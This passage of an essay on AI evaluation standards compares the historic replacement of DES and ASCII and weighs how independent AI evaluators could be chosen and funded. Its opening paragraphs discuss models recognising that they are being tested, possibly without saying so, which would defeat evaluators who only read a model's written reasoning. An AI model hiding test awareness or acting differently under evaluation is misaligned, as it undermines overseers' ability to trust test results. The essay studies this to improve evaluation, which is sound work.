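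The closest evidence concerns whether models can recognise tests. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues had models judge which of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets of tests and real use, were tests. Given a random test and a random real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. The models were better at spotting tests of agents than tests in chat. But the transcripts differed in many ways besides how familiar their format was, such as how realistic the situation seemed.

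A better experiment would put the same medical questions into two equally artificial formats, one copied from a famous benchmark and one absent from the models' training data. Researchers would compare how often the models' answers mentioned a test and, more importantly, whether the advice changed. They could repeat this in Swahili, where a model might be less likely to recognise a test if most of the tests in its training data were in English.

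They would also need to look beyond what the model writes. According to 凤凰网科技, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could work without writing anything down and still solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Such a model may also be able to recognise a test without mentioning it, in which case an evaluator who only searches its written reasoning for the word "test" would miss this.

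## When early standards were replaced and what made that possible

A test with serious gaps does limited harm if evaluators soon replace it. Two American computing standards, one for encryption and one for text, spread around the world before better ones replaced them. Both changes took decades, and some users outside the United States waited much longer than others.

### From DES to AES

In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a method of scrambling data with a secret key so that only someone who has the key can read it. According to Smid (2021), in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, DES became the de facto standard in American industry and protected bank transfers around the world. Miles Smid led the work on its replacement at NIST, so this is an insider's account.

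From the start, critics worried that the key was too short. A DES key has 56 bits, and an attacker can try all 2⁵⁶ possible keys. Each extra bit doubles the work. Participants in a 1977 government workshop found 56 bits acceptable but thought 64 would have been better. Users abroad had less protection, because US export rules limited many products to 40-bit keys.

About every five years, NIST asked the public whether to withdraw, revise or renew DES. It renewed the method unchanged in 1983, 1987 and 1993. Organisations with a lot of DES equipment installed tended to support renewal unless someone could identify a major weakness. But at the third renewal, NIST said in *Revision of FIPS 46-1 DES as FIPS 46-2* that it would consider stronger alternatives in 1998.

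Outsiders then proved the weakness in public. In 1997 the company RSA Laboratories challenged anyone to read a message encrypted with DES, and volunteers using thousands of computers did it in 96 days. Some people doubted that a real attacker could gather so much computing power. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and two partners built a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours. At the same speed, a comparable search would have taken about 20 months for a 64-bit key and three seconds for a 40-bit one.

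NIST had already announced its plan for a new standard in January 1997, before this demonstration, but the demonstration made further delay much harder to defend. In 1999 NIST restricted DES to older systems and recommended Triple DES, which applies DES three times with different keys. Triple DES was more secure than DES but about three times slower.

The US government had already failed with one possible successor. In 1993 it proposed a chip with a secret encryption method and a way for officials to recover the keys under a court order. Five outside experts inspected the method and found no significant risk. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw in the key-recovery system. Few customers wanted the chip, and American companies doubted that foreigners would buy it.

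NIST ran an open competition for the new standard, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It received 15 complete entries from ten countries, published them and invited everyone to attack them. Few academics had come to the first workshop, on NIST's campus, so NIST held the later meetings alongside conferences that cryptographers already attended. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, over four other finalists, including one from IBM. Rijndael became AES in 2001. Users can choose a key of 128, 192 or 256 bits, so they can strengthen their encryption without waiting for another standard.

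Most users moved to AES slowly. Leech, Ferris and Scott (2018), in *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017*, surveyed organisations for NIST. On average, private organisations first used AES in a data centre in 2010 and finished moving their data centres to it in 2014. NIST had withdrawn DES itself in 2005, but the delay wasn't necessarily a mistake, because Triple DES still gave reasonable protection.

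Switching costs seem to have slowed the change a little. Among 41 respondents in banking and finance, 41% said that these costs were high. Those respondents took an average of 5.2 years from their first data centre to their last, compared with 4.4 years for the others. The sample is small and people were recalling decisions often many years old, but the result is consistent with costs that delayed users but did not stop them from switching.

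### From ASCII to UTF-8

Computers store text as numbers. ASCII, an American standard first published in 1963, assigns the numbers 0 to 127 to the English letters, digits, punctuation marks and some control signals. It has no number for é, let alone for Arabic or Chinese characters. Other countries wrote their own standards, such as Japan's in 1978 and China's in 1980. These worked well within each country, but a Japanese document could appear as nonsense on a computer that expected a different encoding.

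Unicode, first published in 1991, assigns a unique number to each character in the scripts it covers. Its designers planned to store each character in two bytes (a byte is eight bits), which would have doubled the size of English files and made them unreadable to many existing programs. In 1992 Ken Thompson and Rob Pike of Bell Labs designed another way to store the same characters, now called UTF-8. An ASCII character keeps its old single byte, whose first bit is always 0. Other characters take two to four bytes, each starting with a 1, so programs can't confuse the two kinds.

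Every existing ASCII file was already a valid UTF-8 file, so an American company could switch without converting anything. By Google's count, Unicode became the most common encoding on the web in December 2007 and reached nearly half of all pages by January 2010. By 2025 more than 98% of websites used UTF-8, according to the survey company W3Techs.

UTF-8 spread on the web partly because it was compatible with ASCII and partly because the web was growing fastest outside the English-speaking countries. The two-byte version of Unicode covered the same characters but wasn't compatible with ASCII. Hardly anyone used it for web pages, though it survived inside Windows and the programming language Java.

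The wait depended on the script:

| Script | Used for | Added to Unicode | Bytes per character in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Latin | English, Swahili | 1991 (in ASCII since the 1960s) | 1 |
| Arabic | Arabic, Farsi | 1991 | 2 |
| Devanagari | Hindi, Nepali | 1991 | 3 |
| Ethiopic | Amharic, Tigrinya | 1999 | 3 |
| N'Ko | Manding languages of West Africa | 2006 | 2 |
| Adlam | Fula, in West Africa | 2016 | 4 |

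Swahili speakers could use ASCII from the start because Swahili needs only plain Latin letters. Amharic speakers waited 36 years after ASCII for the shared standard to include their script, and longer for fonts and keyboards. The ASCII-compatible design also kept a small advantage for English. The word "fever" takes 5 bytes, while its Hindi equivalent, *bukhār*, which has five characters in Devanagari, takes 15. The difference matters little now that storage is cheap, but it mattered more on early phones and slow connections.

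In Myanmar, the delay created a separate lock-in. Unicode added Burmese in 1999, but its early support was poor, and most people adopted a font called Zawgyi, which uses Unicode's numbers for different characters. Later phones could display Unicode properly, but anyone who switched alone saw their friends' messages as gibberish. In 2018 Facebook said font problems were one reason it received so few reports of hate speech in Burmese. The government set 1 October 2019 as the date for a joint switch to Unicode, and Facebook built software to convert messages between the two.

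### The same mechanisms in AI testing

Encryption and text encoding differ from AI testing in who benefits from a better standard. A bank that kept using DES risked its own money, and a website that could display Hindi gained readers. A developer that keeps an easy AI test mainly puts other people at risk, and a harder test could lower its score. The replacement of DES and ASCII is therefore good evidence that people can replace a worldwide standard, but weaker evidence that AI developers would want to.

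With a fixed review date, critics don't have to persuade anyone to hold a review. But DES passed three reviews, partly because the organisations with the most to say were already using it. A review of an AI test should therefore invite comments from people the test might overlook, and examine scores and reported failures for each language. DES's five-year review interval is far too long for AI, and California must revise its criteria regularly but has no fixed interval for doing so. A standard could also expire after two years unless a committee renewed it, but a late committee could leave companies with no valid test.

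The failure of DES was unusually easy to prove in public, because someone either could read the secret message or couldn't. A similar contest for AI might offer a prize to the first team to show that a certified chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in a language its maker supports. Independent doctors would have to judge the answers, and the rules would need to set how many failures counted, since a single bad reply wouldn't prove much.

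People who look for such failures also need protection. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often have reporting channels, legal protections and rewards. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* notes that general-purpose AI doesn't yet have an equivalent system. If a developer can close the account of a doctor in Nairobi for trying to get bad advice from a model, fewer doctors will test models this way.

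An open competition like the one that produced AES could also produce an AI test. A standards body could publish its requirements for a Swahili medical test, collect entries from several countries, have reviewers look for mistakes and try the best five on the same models. But NIST offered no money, only the honour of winning and good research topics for those who attacked the entries. That can be enough for a cryptographer with a university salary but probably not for a nurse in Nairobi. Most test questions also have to stay hidden from developers, unlike the design of AES, which is secure even when public. The organisers could therefore show the questions only to reviewers from several countries.

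When an evaluation standard lacks a language, backward compatibility is the easiest mechanism to copy. A separately scored module of 200 Swahili questions would leave the Dublin company's English results as comparable as before, much as UTF-8 left ASCII files valid. If two clinicians each spent 15 minutes checking every question, the work would take 100 hours. But an optional module may never be written, just as some scripts have never been added to Unicode. A buyer or regulator therefore has to require a module for every language in which the company offers the chatbot.

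A new test format is harder to add, because old scores then need a conversion like the one between Europe's old driving cycle and the WLTP. Suppose 40 chatbots take both tests during a year of overlap. They average 88% on multiple choice, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 4 points, and 70% on conversations, with a standard deviation of 8. A simple conversion is

conversation score = 70 + (8 ÷ 4) × (multiple-choice score − 88)

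so the old pass mark of 85% corresponds to 64% on the new test. This works only if chatbots that do well on one test usually do well on the other. If they don't, the two formats measure different things, and evaluators should publish both scores without pretending to convert them.

The period of overlap also needs an end. NIST's *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard* (1999) expected Triple DES and AES to coexist so that users could move gradually. This protected users who couldn't switch quickly. If old and new AI tests both stayed in use, however, developers could keep showing buyers whichever result looked better. A regulator could accept both tests for one year and then only the new one, while giving small evaluators extra time or money.

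### Standardise now or wait?

For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write or use AI standards, with a focus on fairness in language models. They argue that formal bodies such as ISO should standardise settled matters and leave the newest technical questions to more flexible institutions. ISO's members have to reach consensus, and a standard typically takes 18 to 36 months, by which time evaluators may have found a better way to test.

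Roberts and Ziosi propose that ISO write general rules for managing and checking AI systems, while bodies such as MLCommons or the national AI institutes write the detailed tests. This split resembles the one in UTF-8, where the list of characters and the way of storing them could change separately. For the Dublin company, a formal standard could require a separate score for each supported language, while a faster body kept the Swahili questions up to date.

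But the faster bodies may represent fewer people. The ISO and IEC committee on AI has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, whereas the Network has ten members. Formal membership doesn't guarantee influence, though. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, and others said delegates from poorer countries often abstain. Large technology companies can place staff in several national committees. Moving the detailed work elsewhere would save time, but it could exclude countries like Kenya and Nigeria, which were only starting to take part.

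The argument against waiting is that AI companies keep releasing models and judging them in the meantime. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that outsiders can't reliably tell whether leading developers' safety claims are true, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, treats outside assessment as a complement to developers' own teams in a report on its members' practices. Developers may bring in assessors at the times and depths they consider most useful. That is a reasonable way to improve a product, but it lets the company decide what outsiders examine.

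The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and considers the case for making it a profession. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The fragmentation is a reason to adopt common rules, though the pace of change is a reason to keep them general.

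DES suggests that an early standard doesn't have to stop progress. When the US government adopted it in 1977, few people outside the military and intelligence agencies studied encryption. By the 1990s there were university courses, annual conferences and many researchers who could design a replacement. DES probably helped by giving them a public method to attack. A first Swahili medical test could similarly teach people how to write a better second one, if they can see how it works and the standards body accepts their improvements.

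A standards body also doesn't have to decide everything at once. It can require evaluators to report which languages they tested, because this is unlikely to become a bad idea. It has much less reason to fix the number of questions or the choice of grader. A bad reporting rule would create some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a bad rule about graders could make every evaluator miss the same failures.

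### Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) argues that an assessment's purpose should determine its scope and how independent the assessor needs to be. It says assessors should disclose their methods, assumptions and the version of the system they examined. It also says policymakers should be specific enough to hold companies to account, but not so specific that assessors stop looking for other problems.

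A 2021 New York City law requires annual bias audits of some automated hiring tools. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), its scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. In early 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders can't tell because the law lets employers decide whether their tools are covered.

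Disclosure would take little effort and would help the clinics in Nairobi immediately. If the certificate named the chatbot's version and said that the laboratory had tested it only in English, the clinics would know what testing was missing, but disclosure wouldn't give anyone a reason to do that testing.

The Federation of American Scientists wants a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors and assign them to developers, who would opt in and pay fees. Developers then couldn't pick a lenient auditor, and auditors wouldn't lose future work over a critical report, as long as the clearinghouse ignored complaints about honest criticism.

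This would move some of the dependence from the auditors to the clearinghouse. If five developers each paid $10 million a year and the two largest threatened to leave, 40% of its income would be at risk. Developers with the worst products might never join. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, and a federal clearinghouse could face the same pressure. The clearinghouse would also become a single gatekeeper, so if its accreditation standards favoured today's English benchmarks, it could entrench them more firmly than a market would. Compulsory fees, and a duty to assign auditors who speak the languages a product supports, would reduce these problems.

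interface's *Position Statement* contains a European plan in which the EU's AI Office would accredit evaluators, and governments would pay for grants and competitions to create more of them. Public money costs taxpayers more but makes new evaluators less dependent on developers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many current assessors as small organisations that are vulnerable to such dependence.

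Supporters of independent verification organisations (IVOs) prefer competition. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs, sets out its main proposal in *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*. Under this proposal, a government would set safety goals, and several IVOs would each write and keep updating their own criteria for meeting them. AI companies could seek certification voluntarily, and states could recognise each other's results. If one IVO kept an outdated test, a rival could offer a better one without waiting for a committee.

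Variety also causes fewer problems in AI testing than in encryption. Nearly half of the respondents who answered a question from Leech and colleagues thought that, without AES, different groups would have used different encryption methods, which would have made it harder to exchange data. Two AI evaluators can do their jobs without using the same test.

However, competition works against patients if the developer can choose which result to publish. Take again five independent evaluators, each with a 60% chance of finding a certain flaw. If the company must publish all five reports, at least one will almost certainly describe it. If it can hide the others and publish a single favourable one, the chance that it has a clean report to show is

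1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92

or 92%, even if every evaluator is honest. One remedy is to make the company register each evaluation before it starts and publish the outcome, as medical researchers do with many clinical trials. This would be cheap, but the rule would have to cover informal trial runs too. Recognition between states also needs a common minimum, or companies will go to the state with the most lenient IVOs.

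The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published minimum conditions for independent work. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the Forum's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that its rules can't stop an evaluator from worrying about future access to models. A clearinghouse could help with access if it had the legal power to demand it, but it would still need rules about evaluators' jobs.

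AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that overlooks a danger may have to pay for the damage, so it has a financial reason to test carefully. The idea has a precedent in Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, also want insurers to use AI standards and audits in deciding whom to cover. Many of them work for insurance companies and would gain from a larger market.

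Insurance would work best where victims can win compensation. A family in Nairobi might not know that a chatbot's advice contributed to a child's death, and might not be able to afford a lawsuit in Dublin. An insurer would then expect few claims from Kenya and have little reason to pay for a Swahili test. Lawmakers could require cover for patients wherever a company sells its product, but that would raise the price and might lead some companies to leave poorer countries.
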